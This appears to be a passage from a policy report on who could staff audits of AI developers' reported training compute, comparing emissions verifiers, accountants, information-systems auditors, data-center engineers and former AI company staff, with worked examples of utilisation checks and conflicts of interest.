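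A verifier can be a large testing company or a single person. According to DEHSt, the German emissions trading authority, Germany certifies individuals as one-person verifiers. This makes it hard to get from the number of organisations to the number of people, but the workload gives a rough idea. Suppose a verifier spends four days on an installation that emits less than 50,000 tonnes a year, eight days on one that emits up to 500,000 tonnes, and 15 days on anything larger:

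- small: 6,186 × 4 = 24,744 person-days
- medium: 1,951 × 8 = 15,608 person-days
- large: 567 × 15 = 8,505 person-days
- total: 48,857 ÷ 180 = about 271 FTE

If each visit and its paperwork took twice as long, the total would be about 543 FTE. The days per installation are assumptions. Many verifiers probably divide their time between the ETS and other work, so the number of people is likely to be higher than the FTE figure. The 15 compute auditors in the previous section's starting case would equal 3% to 6% of this workforce.

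Emissions verifiers also work across borders, an arrangement that would help countries with only one or two AI developers. In 2024, 25 countries reported active installation verifiers accredited in another country. The Luxembourg government says its accreditation body does not cover the ETS, and it lists five verification companies active in the country, all from Belgium, France, Germany or Spain.

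The quality of the verifiers' work is harder to judge. In 2024, national authorities rejected 37 verified reports from installations, equivalent to about 0.4% of the number of installations. Only one verifier had its accreditation suspended, and none lost it. But some authorities check reports much more thoroughly than others. France analysed 30% of reports in detail and rejected 30 of them, while Sweden analysed 5% and reported no rejections. The low overall rejection rate is therefore only weak evidence that verifiers catch most errors.

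### The carbon border levy and the verifiers' calendar

Many of the same companies are now preparing for the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), an EU levy on the emissions from making certain imports, including steel, aluminium, cement and fertilisers. Importers may declare default values or actual emissions, but a verifier must check actual emissions. DEKRA's *CBAM Verification* (2026) gives the mark-up on most default values as 10% for 2026, 20% for 2027 and 30% from 2028. DEKRA sells help with preparing for verification, so it benefits from demand for verification, but the mark-ups give importers a reason to want verified data.

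So far, accreditation has been under more strain than fieldwork. According to Argus' *No CBAM verification in 2026* (2026), DEHSt said in January that verification cannot start until 2027 because it needs data for the whole year. Importers must then declare their 2026 emissions by 30 September that year. European co-operation for Accreditation (2026) recorded that, by March 2026, several national bodies intended to accredit verifiers for this work, including those of Austria, Belgium and Croatia.

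Some large companies had to wait until late in the year for accreditation. SGS, a testing company, still had applications pending in Belgium and Italy when one of its managers spoke at a conference in late September, according to SteelOrbis' *Jerónimo Casas* (2026). Germany's accreditation body approved TÜV SÜD on 18 November, according to Pollution Online's *TÜV SÜD Receives CBAM Accreditation* (2026). Meanwhile, verifiers have been selling "pre-verification", a preliminary check that one of Argus's market sources said could take four to six weeks.

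The supply of verifiers will be tested in 2027, when they will have about nine months to visit plants around the world. Accountancy Europe (2026), a federation of accountants' professional bodies, notes that the first year requires a physical visit in every case. SteelOrbis' *EURANIMI calls for CBAM deadline extension* reports a metal importers' association's warning that there are too few accredited verifiers. The association has an interest in the matter because it wants a later deadline, but the Luxembourg government also expects a possible temporary shortage and gives this as the reason for the reduced mark-ups in 2026 and 2027.

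Some places may have particular trouble finding verifiers. In April, UNIAN's *Украина уже теряет миллионы из-за СВАМ* quoted a representative of the mining company Ferrexpo as saying that Ukraine had no accredited CBAM verifiers and that EU verifiers were reluctant to travel there during the war.

For compute auditing, when verifiers are available matters more than how many there are. ETS operators submit their verified reports by 31 March, so a regulator could normally hope to borrow verifiers in the quieter months that follow, but in 2027 CBAM work will occupy much of that time. Recruitment may become easier in 2028, when verifiers will be able to replace some physical visits with virtual ones. According to National Law Review's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026), they must still visit in person at least every two years. This improvement may not last, because the Commission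 has proposed extending CBAM to more products.

### What financial auditors can already check

Financial auditing draws on a far larger profession. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.6 million accountants and auditors in 2024, though many prepare accounts or do tax work and never audit anyone. The profession has worried about recruitment. The American Institute of CPAs counted about 55,000 accounting degrees in the 2023–24 academic year, roughly 7% fewer than a year earlier, although enrolment has since shown signs of recovery. A shortage on this scale makes hiring more expensive and firms less willing to release staff, but a regulator could still find 15 auditors.

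These auditors know how to test whether a list of assets is true and complete. To test whether the listed chips exist, an auditor picks entries from the asset register and looks for the machines. To find chips missing from the register, the auditor picks machines in the data center or delivery notes from the supplier and looks for them in the register. The auditor also checks that orders, delivery notes and invoices agree. This work requires little knowledge of what a chip does, but the auditor must be able to tell one model from another.

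Cloud bills allow a similar check for rented chips. At an assumed price of $2.50 an hour, the 34.56 million chip-hours in the invented run would cost $86.4 million. If the developer's ledger shows payments of $100 million to the cloud company, the other $13.6 million could have paid for about 5.4 million more chip-hours. Adding them to the run at 40% utilisation would raise the total from 9.95×10^25 to about 1.15×10^26 FLOP, above the American threshold. The money may instead have gone on data storage, networking or unrelated jobs. An accountant can find the gap and ask for an explanation, but may need an engineer to judge whether it is plausible.

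An ordinary audit of a developer's accounts can't replace a compute audit. Financial auditors often set materiality at around 5% of pre-tax profit. For a hypothetical company that earns $50 billion before tax, that would be $2.5 billion. A cluster of 16,000 chips, at an assumed $30,000 each, would cost $480 million, so the auditor could reasonably sign the accounts without examining the cluster that matters for the compute threshold.

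### The rules for relying on a specialist

Financial auditors already depend on people with knowledge they lack. For example, actuaries help them check pension liabilities, and geologists help them check oil reserves. The main international standard for this is ISA 620, *Using the Work of an Auditor's Expert*. For audits of American listed companies, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard AS 1210 covers outside specialists whom the auditor hires.

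Under both standards, the auditor first assesses whether the specialist is competent and objective, and the two agree on what the specialist will do. The auditor then evaluates the specialist's work, including the data, methods and significant assumptions behind it, and considers whether it fits the other evidence. Under ISA 620, the auditor remains solely responsible for the audit opinion, even when relying on a specialist.

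Both standards concern audits of financial statements. A separate report on training compute would fit better under ISAE 3000, the general international standard for other kinds of assurance. ISAE 3000 also allows the use of experts, but the person in charge must know enough about the subject to accept responsibility for the conclusion.

An accountant could therefore lead a compute audit with a cluster engineer as the technical expert. The accountant could confirm that the engineer used the reconciled number of chips, took the logs from the right system and had no financial tie to the developer. Judging the engineer's assumption of 40% utilisation would be harder, because the accountant would need to know at least what evidence could support that number and what a competing estimate would look like. Under the standards, an audit could use fewer engineers but would still need at least one.

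### Information-systems auditors

Information-systems auditors check the computer systems that an organisation's records depend on. They examine who can change a record, whether the system logs each change, and whether backups match the original. Many work for accounting firms, but their training differs from a financial auditor's. Their main professional body, ISACA, has awarded its Certified Information Systems Auditor qualification to well over 100,000 people since the late 1970s, and in 2025 it added a credential in auditing AI. The PCAOB regards information technology as a specialised area of auditing, so under AS 1210 an IT expert counts as a member of the audit team rather than an outside specialist.

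These auditors already use methods similar to those needed for parts of a compute audit. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tell auditors to get a complete inventory of the models a company developed or modified during the audit period and check it against training job logs, stored model architectures and deployment systems. A compute auditor would do much the same to find jobs missing from a reported total, then work out how much compute each job used.

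*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) is more explicit about which skills carry over. According to this design study for auditors who work within a company's own governance, traditional IT and security audit skills "transfer effectively" to the systems around a model, such as access controls and monitoring, but audits of the model itself require scarce AI safety specialists. This is a reasoned judgement, since the study did not test any auditors. A compute audit needs little of the knowledge that makes those specialists scarce.

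Some information-systems auditors may also have audited AI developers already. Gomez and colleagues note that developers obtain security certifications such as ISO standards and SOC 2 reports, and that OpenAI and Anthropic disclose theirs. Auditors who did that work have experience getting evidence from an AI company, though a security audit does not have to cover a training cluster.

The largest accounting firms are also building AI assurance businesses. PwC launched a service in 2025, and Deloitte, EY and KPMG have announced or started similar work. Much of this work assesses whether a company's AI tools are reliable and well governed, so it shows commercial interest but is weaker evidence that the firms have people who understand training clusters. A firm's other services could also disqualify it from auditing a developer. Casas, the SGS manager, said that under CBAM a company that set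 up an installation's monitoring system cannot verify that system, and that using a sister company does not automatically remove the conflict. If compute audits followed the same rule, a consultancy that designed a developer's compute records could not audit them.

### What happened when auditors entered new fields

CBAM is a useful test of how quickly an assurance profession can take on new work, because the work is so similar to what verifiers already do. According to National Law Review, its methods for monitoring emissions closely follow those of the ETS. Yet TÜV SÜD received its accreditation almost exactly a year after the Commission adopted the accreditation rules on 20 November 2025. Administration took up much of that year. According to the Luxembourg government, accreditation bodies spent several months of 2026 in training before they could train verifiers.

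DEHSt explains that ETS accreditation is specific to groups of activities, and the European Commission took the same approach for CBAM. A verification company therefore has to show competence in each group it wants to cover. If regulators treated training compute as another group, even an experienced verifier of steelworks would have to qualify separately for it. There is no agreement yet on what a candidate should know, so the first accreditations could easily take longer than CBAM's. A regulator that needed auditors sooner could appoint a few people directly and build the formal scheme later.

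Technical specialists can also move into assurance. In November, CARES, a British body that certifies reinforcing steel, announced that it had obtained CBAM accreditation from the Dutch accreditation council (Haas, 2026, *CARES secures accreditation for EU CBAM verification*). It could apply in the Netherlands because verifiers from outside the EU may apply to any national body that offers CBAM accreditation (Ireland's EPA, *Accreditation and Verification*). An organisation that already inspects data centers might similarly enter compute auditing by adding formal assurance procedures to its technical knowledge.

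Financial auditors moved further from their original field when they began checking sustainability reports, which cover subjects such as emissions, water use and working conditions. Surveys by the International Federation of Accountants suggest that audit firms and their affiliates now do a little over half of this work for large companies. Engineering, testing and consulting firms do most of the rest. Accountants can clearly win business in a technical field, but their market share does not show how many errors they find.

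Most of these sustainability reports also come with only limited assurance, in which the auditor does less work and states that nothing suggested a material error. ETS verification requires reasonable assurance, a higher level in which the auditor concludes that the report is free of material error. Limited assurance might be enough for a run of 5×10^26 FLOP that the developer admits is over the threshold, but it would be of little use for a reported total of 9.95×10^25, just under the threshold.

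The newest international standard for this work, ISSA 5000, is open to practitioners who are not accountants. Under the standard, which was written after years of practice in the field, the leader of an engagement is expected to be competent in both assurance and sustainability.

### Which steps carry over, and where an auditor could be fooled

The table below gives estimates of what an experienced member of each profession could do after a few weeks of training. The estimates are inferred from the work these people do now.

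| Step | Emissions verifier | Financial auditor | Information-systems auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide which runs count | With machine learning advice | With machine learning advice | With machine learning advice |
| Reconcile the number of chips | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read scheduler logs | Simple cases | Simple cases | Mostly |
| Test whether someone altered the logs | In part | In part | Yes |
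| Check electricity records | Yes, but not what they imply about utilisation | Bills only | In part |
| Recompute the total | Arithmetic only | Arithmetic only | Arithmetic only |
| Judge errors and write the report | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The weakness in recomputation is easiest to see with utilisation. Suppose that breakdowns and planned pauses stop the invented run for nine of its 90 days. The chips achieve 45% of their peak speed on the other 81 days, which is an average of 40.5% over the full 90. There are two correct ways to calculate the total and one tempting wrong one:

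- 81 days at 45%: about 1.01×10^26 FLOP
- 90 days at 40.5%: about 1.01×10^26 FLOP
- 81 days at 40.5%: about 9.07×10^25 FLOP

The last calculation subtracts the lost time twice and puts the run below 10^26. Both inputs are true, and the developer could produce a genuine record for each. An auditor who checked each input separately, and then the multiplication, would approve a total that is 10% too low.

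An emissions verifier has a fair chance of noticing this, because the same kind of problem arises with fuels. If an operator weighs its coal wet, it cannot multiply that weight by an emission factor for dry coal. Verifiers learn to check whether two numbers have the same basis, but to do that here, they would need to know that utilisation can be averaged over different periods.

Monitoring software can also mislead a newcomer. Common tools report a chip's "utilisation" as the share of time it was running any program, so a chip can score close to 100% while performing less than half of the operations it is capable of. A utilisation chart would look nearly the same whether the developer's run achieved 40% or 45% of peak speed, so an auditor could not use it to verify the 40% figure.

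The best remedy is to compare the claimed utilisation with the speed of training. If the invented model has one trillion active parameters, each token takes about 6×10^12 operations. While the cluster is running, 40% utilisation means about 2.1 million tokens a second and 45% means 2.4 million. An auditor from any of the three professions could learn this calculation in a day and compare the result with the developer's training logs. It is much harder to tell whether those logs cover the whole run, whether a sudden drop in speed has an innocent cause, or whether 2.1 million tokens a second is suspiciously slow for that cluster, and the auditor needs someone who has run a cluster to answer those questions.

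## Data-center and supercomputing engineers

Data-center and supercomputing engineers work in four occupations that outsiders often lump together. People in each one read different evidence and could carry out different parts of an audit. For example, a performance engineer, who tunes training jobs to run faster, could judge whether 2.1 million tokens a second is suspiciously slow for a particular cluster, but most people who work in data centers could not.

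| Occupation | Evidence they can read | Audit steps they could carry out |
|---|---|---|
| Facility engineer (power and cooling) | Electricity meters, cooling loads, wiring diagrams | Check that meters cover every power supply, turn readings into running hours |
| Hardware technician | Chip labels, delivery notes, cabling, repair records | Count chips, confirm their model, trace cables |
| Cluster administrator | Scheduler logs, user permissions, configuration history | List the jobs, add up chip-hours, find out who could alter the logs |
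| Performance engineer | Training logs, measurements from inside the chips | Test the utilisation figure, judge explanations for slow periods |

These are generalisations, and at a small centre one person may do two of the jobs.

Auditors need cluster administrators because a training run rarely appears in the records as a single job. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) describes how the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre supported the training of Apertus, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips. The run was a chain of jobs, each continuing where the last one stopped. A separate cluster of older chips prepared data and ran evaluations. Staff also moved machines between clusters to meet release deadlines, by changing labels in the management software. An auditor who looked for one large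 job on one cluster would undercount the compute used. An administrator would know to add up the jobs in the chain, ask for the other cluster's logs and check when the labels changed.

Compute totals for the same project can differ several-fold even when everyone reports honestly. The report on the model's next version, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), gives about 2 million chip-hours for the logged production runs, while the whole project was allocated 9 million. The smaller figure omits post-training, evaluation, trial runs, idle reserved time and some phases missing from the log. An administrator can supply both numbers, but someone with machine learning knowledge has to decide how much of the difference counts. Under the Commission's rules, at least the post-training counts.

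### Testing a reported utilisation figure

Apertus also provides real numbers for a utilisation check. According to its technical report, *Apertus* (2025), training on 15 trillion tokens took 6.74×10^24 FLOP and about 6 million chip-hours. This is 3.1×10^14 operations per second per chip, or 31% of a 16-bit peak of about 10^15. A performance engineer would compare this with the training speed. Coles and colleagues measured about 723 tokens per second per chip on 4,096 chips. At about 4.5×10^11 operations per token, this is 32.5% of peak, close to the first figure.

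But the 6 million hours leave out failures and downtime. The technical report estimates that the training would realistically take 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million chip-hours, and its energy estimate of 5 gigawatt-hours fits the longer time. An auditor who multiplied 8.8 million hours by 32.5% of peak speed would get 1.03×10^25 FLOP and wrongly put Apertus above the EU threshold. The engineer would spot the mistake, because chips processing 723 tokens a second each would have got through 23 trillion tokens in that time, not 15 trillion.

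A developer with something to hide would be harder to check. Suppose the developer of the invented run in the first section reports an average utilisation of 40% over 90 days, for a total of 9.95×10^25 FLOP. It saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model from which training can restart after a failure, after every billion tokens. The model has one trillion active parameters, so the cluster would take 7 minutes 49 seconds to process a billion tokens at 40% utilisation and 6 minutes 57 seconds at 45%. The engineer finds that the checkpoints are usually 6 minutes 57 seconds apart, so the chips achieved 45% while they were training. The 40% average can be right only if training was stopped for a total of ten of the 90 days.

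The engineer then looks for those ten days in the job logs. They show a failure every three hours, 720 in all, and each restart took ten minutes. Each failure also wiped out the work since the last checkpoint, which on average is half an interval:

- restarts: 720 × 10 minutes = 5 days
- repeated training: 720 × 3.5 minutes = 1.75 days
- still to explain: 10 − 6.75 = 3.25 days

This allowance for failures is already generous, since equally frequent failures caused an estimated loss of only 1% for Llama 3 (see the first section).

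The checkpoint interval gives the engineer a way to check the failure rate itself. Engineers often set the interval with the Young–Daly formula, as the Apertus team did:

interval = √(2 × time to save a checkpoint × average time between failures)

If each save pauses training for nine seconds and failures come every three hours, the best interval between saves is about 7 minutes 21 seconds, close to what the developer chose. A developer that saved only every two hours would lose about a third of its work at that failure rate, so the engineer would doubt either the failure log or the checkpoint log.

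Suppose the developer says that planned maintenance took up the other 3.25 days. An auditor can check this against the electricity meter. If each chip draws 900 watts when working and 200 when idle, the cluster's chips draw 14.4 megawatts during training and 3.2 megawatts during a stoppage. Restarts and maintenance together should appear as 8.25 days of low power. If the meter shows only five days of low power, the maintenance did not happen, and the run trained productively for 83.25 days at 45%. The total is then about 1.04×10^26 FLOP, above the American threshold.

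The engineer uses the meter here to measure time, which is much easier than using it to count operations. Baker and colleagues suggest measuring chip-hours with electricity meters on the power supply to each server, but see no simple way to deduce how fast a chip is computing, since utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%. The Swiss engineers, for example, changed a setting that moved power from the chips' memory to their processors, and training sped up within the same power limit. Total energy would not settle the invented case either, because the two accounts of the missing days differ by only about 3%.

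Some chips count their own operations. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) notes that Nvidia's H100 has such counters, which Nvidia designed for debugging, but considers them weak evidence against someone determined to cheat. A performance engineer could still compare the counts with the other records. To hide the extra 3.25 days of training, the developer would have to alter the checkpoint times, the failure log or the meter readings while keeping all the records consistent.

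There are also innocent reasons for a slow run. Early in the Apertus training, speed varied widely because other users' work slowed the shared storage and a driver fault interfered with memory. Someone who has dealt with such problems would know that slow storage is a reasonable explanation, and would check whether checkpoints were further apart in time during the weeks when the developer says storage was slow.

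### Counting chips and tracing cables

Technicians would have much more to do under proposals for verifying international AI agreements, which are designed for the possibility that a government is cheating. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose that countries declare where their AI chips are and that inspectors visit to look for a random sample of them. Cameras and controls at the doors would show whether anyone moved chips between visits. Scher and Thiergart consider this technically feasible today, though politically difficult. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) would also have inspectors confirm that the chips are approved models and look for signs of tampering. Inspectors would need to do more than read labels, because Scher and Thiergart do not think basic serial numbers would stop a determined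 adversary.

The sampling itself is manageable. If 1% of the chips on an inventory do not exist, the chance that a random sample of *n* chips includes at least one of them is about

1 − 0.99^*n*

A sample of 300 chips gives a 95% chance, whether the cluster has 16,000 chips or 100,000. At an assumed ten minutes per chip, one technician would need 50 hours to check the sample. The technician would also have to do the reverse check described in the previous section, matching machines on the floor to the inventory.

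Cabling matters because chips can train a large model together efficiently only if fast links connect them. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) allows limits on the speed of these links, to distinguish running existing models from training new ones. Technicians would have to trace the cables to confirm that nobody had added a faster connection. The draft also provides for continuous on-site verification, citing the precedent of American slaughterhouses, which may not operate without a government inspector present.

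Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes devices that record a fingerprint of the traffic entering and leaving AI servers. Inspectors would confirm that the devices are correctly placed and wired, but would not have to examine the inside of a chip. Facility engineers would do the inspections that Baker and colleagues suggest, looking for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators and checking whether the metered power is consistent with the cooling equipment and the heat that leaves the building.

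An audit of a company's compute report would need only some of this. Counting a sample of the chips and checking the meters would take a small team a few days, and the network layout would show how many chips could have worked on one training run.

Chips may eventually do part of the counting. In the talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne (2025) explained that existing devices can prove cryptographically that they are, for example, genuine Nvidia chips with current security updates. He wants to combine such proofs with tamper-evident cameras and access controls so that outsiders can verify a whole data center. Much of the technology exists but has no standards yet. Auditors would still need technicians to confirm that the chips responding over the network are the ones in the building.

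### Shortages of data-center staff

Data-center operators are already short of people. The Uptime Institute, which advises and certifies them, surveyed owners and operators in April and May 2026. *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports that 53% had difficulty finding qualified candidates, up from 46% a year earlier, and that 28% had lost staff to competitors. The most common skills gaps were in electrical work (38%, up from 25% in 2023), junior operations (38%), operations management (35%) and mechanical work (34%).

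An earlier staffing survey by the Uptime Institute (2025) found that junior facilities employees were in the shortest supply and left most often, and that shortages were worse at colocation companies, which rent out space in their data centers, than at companies running their own. The institute also reported that colocation companies had recruited more students and expanded mentoring, but their overall staffing had not improved. Almost a quarter of respondents in the Uptime Institute's *Survey highlights industry staffing crisis* (2025) called retention their greatest challenge.

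These surveys mostly describe the labour market for facility engineers and technicians, and a compute audit needs little of their time. Most data centers in the 2026 survey have no racks that draw 30 kilowatts or more, as AI training racks often do, so few of their staff have worked on a large training cluster. The shortages will slow recruitment, but they would not prevent a regulator from finding the handful of people in the earlier headcount. Donnellan and colleagues attribute the shortages partly to experienced operations staff retiring, and some of those retirees could inspect meters and generators part-time without leaving an employer short.

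Cloud companies and AI developers are the main competitors for cluster administrators and performance engineers. It is hard to establish how many of these engineers cloud companies hire, because their public headcounts rarely show it. Microsoft's annual reports, for example, have grouped data-center operations with product support, consulting and manufacturing. Demand is probably rising, since Donnellan and colleagues expect AI to move more work to cloud services and report growing demand for specialist operational expertise.

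### University supercomputing centres

University supercomputing centres employ administrators and performance engineers who do not work for AI companies. Outside the national laboratories, which have larger machines, the Swiss centre is among the best examples. Its staff found a flaw in how the network handled congestion, worked around an operating-system fault that crashed machines during long jobs, and helped keep a training run going for about three months. They also published an account of what went wrong, which commercial developers seldom do in such detail.

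These engineers have less experience of the scale that matters most to regulators. The Apertus run used about one-fifteenth of the compute at which the American laws apply, on a quarter as many chips as the invented run. Some faults appeared only when the job grew. One fault made start-up crashes almost certain at full scale, although the same code and settings had seemed sound in tests. An engineer who is used to running jobs on 4,000 chips may therefore misjudge what is normal on 100,000. Few engineers have even this much experience. Coles and colleagues describe the project as the first of its kind for academia at that model size.

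A regulator could arrange for university engineers to spend time on larger clusters, and could borrow them instead of hiring them. Six engineers who each gave 30 days a year would provide 180 days, equal to one full-time auditor in the earlier headcount, and their main jobs would keep their skills current. Better tools could also let the experts do more in the same time. The Swiss centre is developing "saturation scorers", which condense many hardware measurements into a simple indication of how hard the chips are working. These are prototypes meant to help users tune their jobs, so an auditor could use them to decide where to look but not to prove a utilisation figure.

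University staff can have conflicts of interest too. The Swiss paper lists twelve authors from the centre, three from HPE, which built the supercomputer, and one from Nvidia, which made the chips. Such ties would matter most if an audit depended on HPE's or Nvidia's records. The centre's engineers also wrote code that made one part of Apertus run about 20% faster, so they could not independently audit that model. But a university centre does not normally get most of its income from a frontier developer, as a specialist audit firm might. A regulator could ask each engineer to declare research funding, donated equipment and joint projects, and exclude anyone with ties to the developer being audited.

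### Habits that engineers would have to change

Engineers rarely learn how to choose a representative sample. An engineer investigating a slow job goes to the machines that look worst. This is the quickest way to repair a cluster, but it gives no basis for a conclusion about all 16,000 chips. The simplest remedy is to have an assurance specialist choose the sample and the engineer check every item in it, including those that look fine.

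Record-keeping is another weakness. Coles and colleagues describe staff gathering data from different systems under time pressure whenever training slowed down. The staff only needed to find the fault, but an auditor also has to record what evidence they examined and which explanations they ruled out, so that a reviewer can repeat the work. The centre is now building catalogues of ready-to-use data on the machines, the network and the progress of each job. If a regulator required developers to keep similar catalogues, every audit could start from the same set of records.

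Professional scepticism may be harder to teach, because most odd readings on a cluster are faults. An engineer who has seen hundreds of failed sensors will tend to accept a failed sensor as the reason for a gap in the power records. Cankaya discusses the same problem in treaty verification, where a mismatch could come from cheating, a hardware error or a mistake in the checking software. He proposes testing the system in advance to learn which false alarms are common, and agreeing on steps for disclosing more evidence until the cause is clear. Similarly, a written rule for compute audits could require the engineer to report every gap above a certain size to the lead auditor, even those with an obvious innocent explanation.

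### Employers that supply the hardware

Many of the best-qualified engineers work for companies that sell or rent hardware to AI developers. A server maker that wants a developer's next order has a reason to avoid offending that developer, and so does a cloud company that rents it thousands of chips. If their engineers did the auditing, these companies would also be reporting on their own work, since the audit relies on their delivery records, bills and specifications.

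Baker and colleagues note that a chip maker could in theory collude with the organisation under inspection, especially if both are in the same country. They therefore suggest estimating a chip's peak speed by comparing the chip with known reference chips, or by taking a sample apart, instead of relying on the manufacturer. Collusion is less likely in an ordinary commercial audit, but the comparison is still worth making because an error in peak speed directly affects the compute total.

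Cankaya suggests that inspectors work in teams of people from diverse backgrounds who watch one another. He intends this mainly to protect the inspected country's secrets from compromised inspectors, but it would also make it harder for one engineer to favour a customer. But if a second engineer repeated every utilisation test, the profession would need more of the people who are hardest to find.

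A stricter remedy is to bar engineers from auditing their employer's customers. This would work for a small colocation company with one or two AI clients, but it would exclude Nvidia's staff from most audits, because most frontier developers use its chips. Google's staff could hardly audit Google's competitors either. Engineers from these companies could still help as witnesses by explaining what a delivery record means or how a counter works. An engineer with no tie to the supplier would then test the explanation and decide whether to accept it.

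## Former AI company staff and the revolving door

People who have worked on large training runs inside AI companies know things that even a good supercomputing engineer may not, such as which jobs a developer tends to leave out of its compute total. They also have more conflicts of interest, because they may own shares in the company they audit, have friends there or want to go back. Financial regulators have long faced the same problem with the revolving door, the movement of staff between companies and those who audit or regulate them. Studies of the revolving door are fairly reassuring on average, but a case at the accounting firm KPMG shows that it can go badly wrong.

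### What insiders know about a compute total

Frontier developers do not publish their internal rules for counting compute, so the examples below are partly inferred from the European Commission's guidelines and published accounts of training runs.

An auditor can easily miss post-training, because a different team often handles it and some of the work may run on machines that normally serve customers. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model produces large numbers of answers, a program scores them, and the model learns from the scores. An auditor who asks only for the main training cluster's scheduler logs could miss the machines that produced the answers. Someone who had worked on post-training would ask for those machines' logs too.

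Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one, raises a similar problem, because the compute used to generate non-public training data with the larger model counts towards the total, even though the larger model's own training does not. For the hypothetical run in the first section, generating about 59 billion tokens with a model that has four trillion active parameters would push the total from 9.95×10^25 FLOP past 10^26, though those tokens would make up less than 0.4% of the run's training data.

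Former staff would also know what an ordinary failure looks like. When a model's error suddenly jumps during training, engineers can go back to an earlier checkpoint and continue from there. Google's researchers reported in 2022 that the error jumped about 20 times while they trained their language model PaLM. Each time, they restarted from about 100 steps before the jump, in a run of some 255,000 steps. Suppose the developer of the invented run achieved 45% utilisation but called ten of the 90 days a failed experiment. If the regulator agreed to exclude those days, the total would fall from 1.12×10^26 to 9.95×10^25 FLOP. An experienced engineer would find the loss of ten days suspicious and check whether the final model descends from a checkpoint saved during those days, in which case they count towards the total.

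Insiders may also know what utilisation is normal on a particular cluster. Meta reported utilisation of 38% to 43% for different configurations used in training Llama 3.1 405B. An outsider can use these figures as a rough guide, but someone who worked on a run knows how many weeks each configuration lasted, and so roughly what the average should be.

Former staff have already helped build the field of AI evaluation. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, had worked at OpenAI. Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after seven years leading policy research and founded AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent audits of AI companies. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for a staff of 14, and some of its donors work at leading AI companies. This shows that some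 insiders want more outside scrutiny, but it is weaker evidence that training engineers would become auditors, since Barnes worked on AI safety research and Brundage on policy.

### Five conflicts of interest

Shares are an easily measured conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues note that many frontier AI experts own shares in frontier companies, and that former employees of private companies may be unable to sell theirs at short notice. An auditor with $3 million of shares in a former employer would lose $30,000 if an audit finding lowered the company's value by 1%. The shares would also be a problem in an audit of a competitor, because the auditor might profit from a finding that brought the competitor under stricter rules. In a market of about ten developers, nearly every audit would involve either the auditor's old company or one of its competitors.

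Former employees usually remain bound by confidentiality agreements. An engineer auditing a former employer may know that a training run is missing from the reported compute total but have no right to tell the rest of the audit team. The engineer can still ask the company for the relevant log, since this discloses nothing the company doesn't already know. The engineer could speak freely to the team only if the company waived the agreement for the audit, which it has little reason to do unless a regulator insists. An engineer auditing a competitor might accidentally reveal the former employer's secrets in conversation.

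Loyalty is harder to detect than a shareholding. An engineer who spent years working with the people who wrote the compute report may accept their explanations too readily. Someone who left after a dispute may be too suspicious of them, and the developer could reasonably object to being audited by a person with a grudge.

Some former staff would also have to review their own work. Someone who wrote a program that logs utilisation is a poor judge of whether the log is accurate. This conflict does not lessen with time, but it concerns only particular runs and systems, so an audit firm can often avoid it by giving the task to someone else.

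The last conflict of interest is the hope of being rehired. AI developers are the obvious employers for people with these skills, so an auditor who wants to move on will probably apply to a company they have audited. The best evidence on whether this makes auditors more lenient comes from finance.

### Do future job prospects soften oversight?

Economists have two rival hypotheses about how the hope of a job in industry affects officials. The rent-seeking hypothesis is that officials go easy on companies to please future employers. The human-capital hypothesis is that they enforce the rules more rigorously, because employers want people with proven expertise.

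deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, tested the two hypotheses on trial lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces American securities law. They traced the careers of 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases of accounting misrepresentation between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the data, 196 were still at the SEC, 103 had joined private law firms and 37 had gone elsewhere. The study measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether there were criminal proceedings as well, and whether the lawyer charged the company's chief executive personally.

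SEC lawyers who later joined law firms obtained larger damages in cases that involved damages, and were about as likely as their colleagues to bring cases with criminal proceedings or charges against the chief executive. The pattern was clearer for those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Moving from the middle of the range to the 75th percentile in how much a firm specialised in this work was associated with 28% higher damages. Criminal proceedings were 6.8% more likely, and charges against the chief executive 7.4% more likely.

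These results favour the human-capital hypothesis, though there were some signs of rent seeking. Among lawyers who went to the specialist firms, enforcement was weaker on some measures if they had been based in Washington or if their new firm employed many former SEC staff. deHaan and colleagues found tougher enforcement only among lawyers who joined specialist firms, and the results held after they allowed for each lawyer's likelihood of leaving. Both findings count against the alternative explanation that abler lawyers win more cases and get better job offers.

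The study covers only cases in which the SEC filed charges, so it could not show whether lawyers had dropped other cases as a favour. This matters for compute auditing because a lenient auditor would probably do something similar, by not asking for a log that might cause trouble. The SEC lawyers also joined law firms, not the companies they had prosecuted. A law firm gains from hiring a formidable opponent, whereas an AI developer might prefer to hire an auditor who had been easy to deal with. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) called the research to date inconclusive on whether the revolving door had weakened the SEC.

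There is less evidence on people who move from industry into oversight, as former AI company staff would. In a smaller dataset of 195 lawyer-case pairings, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference in results between lawyers who had come from private law firms and the rest. That is mildly encouraging, but a former AI engineer is more likely to own shares in the company being audited than a lawyer from a private firm is to own shares in the defendant.

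### Inspectors who joined audit firms

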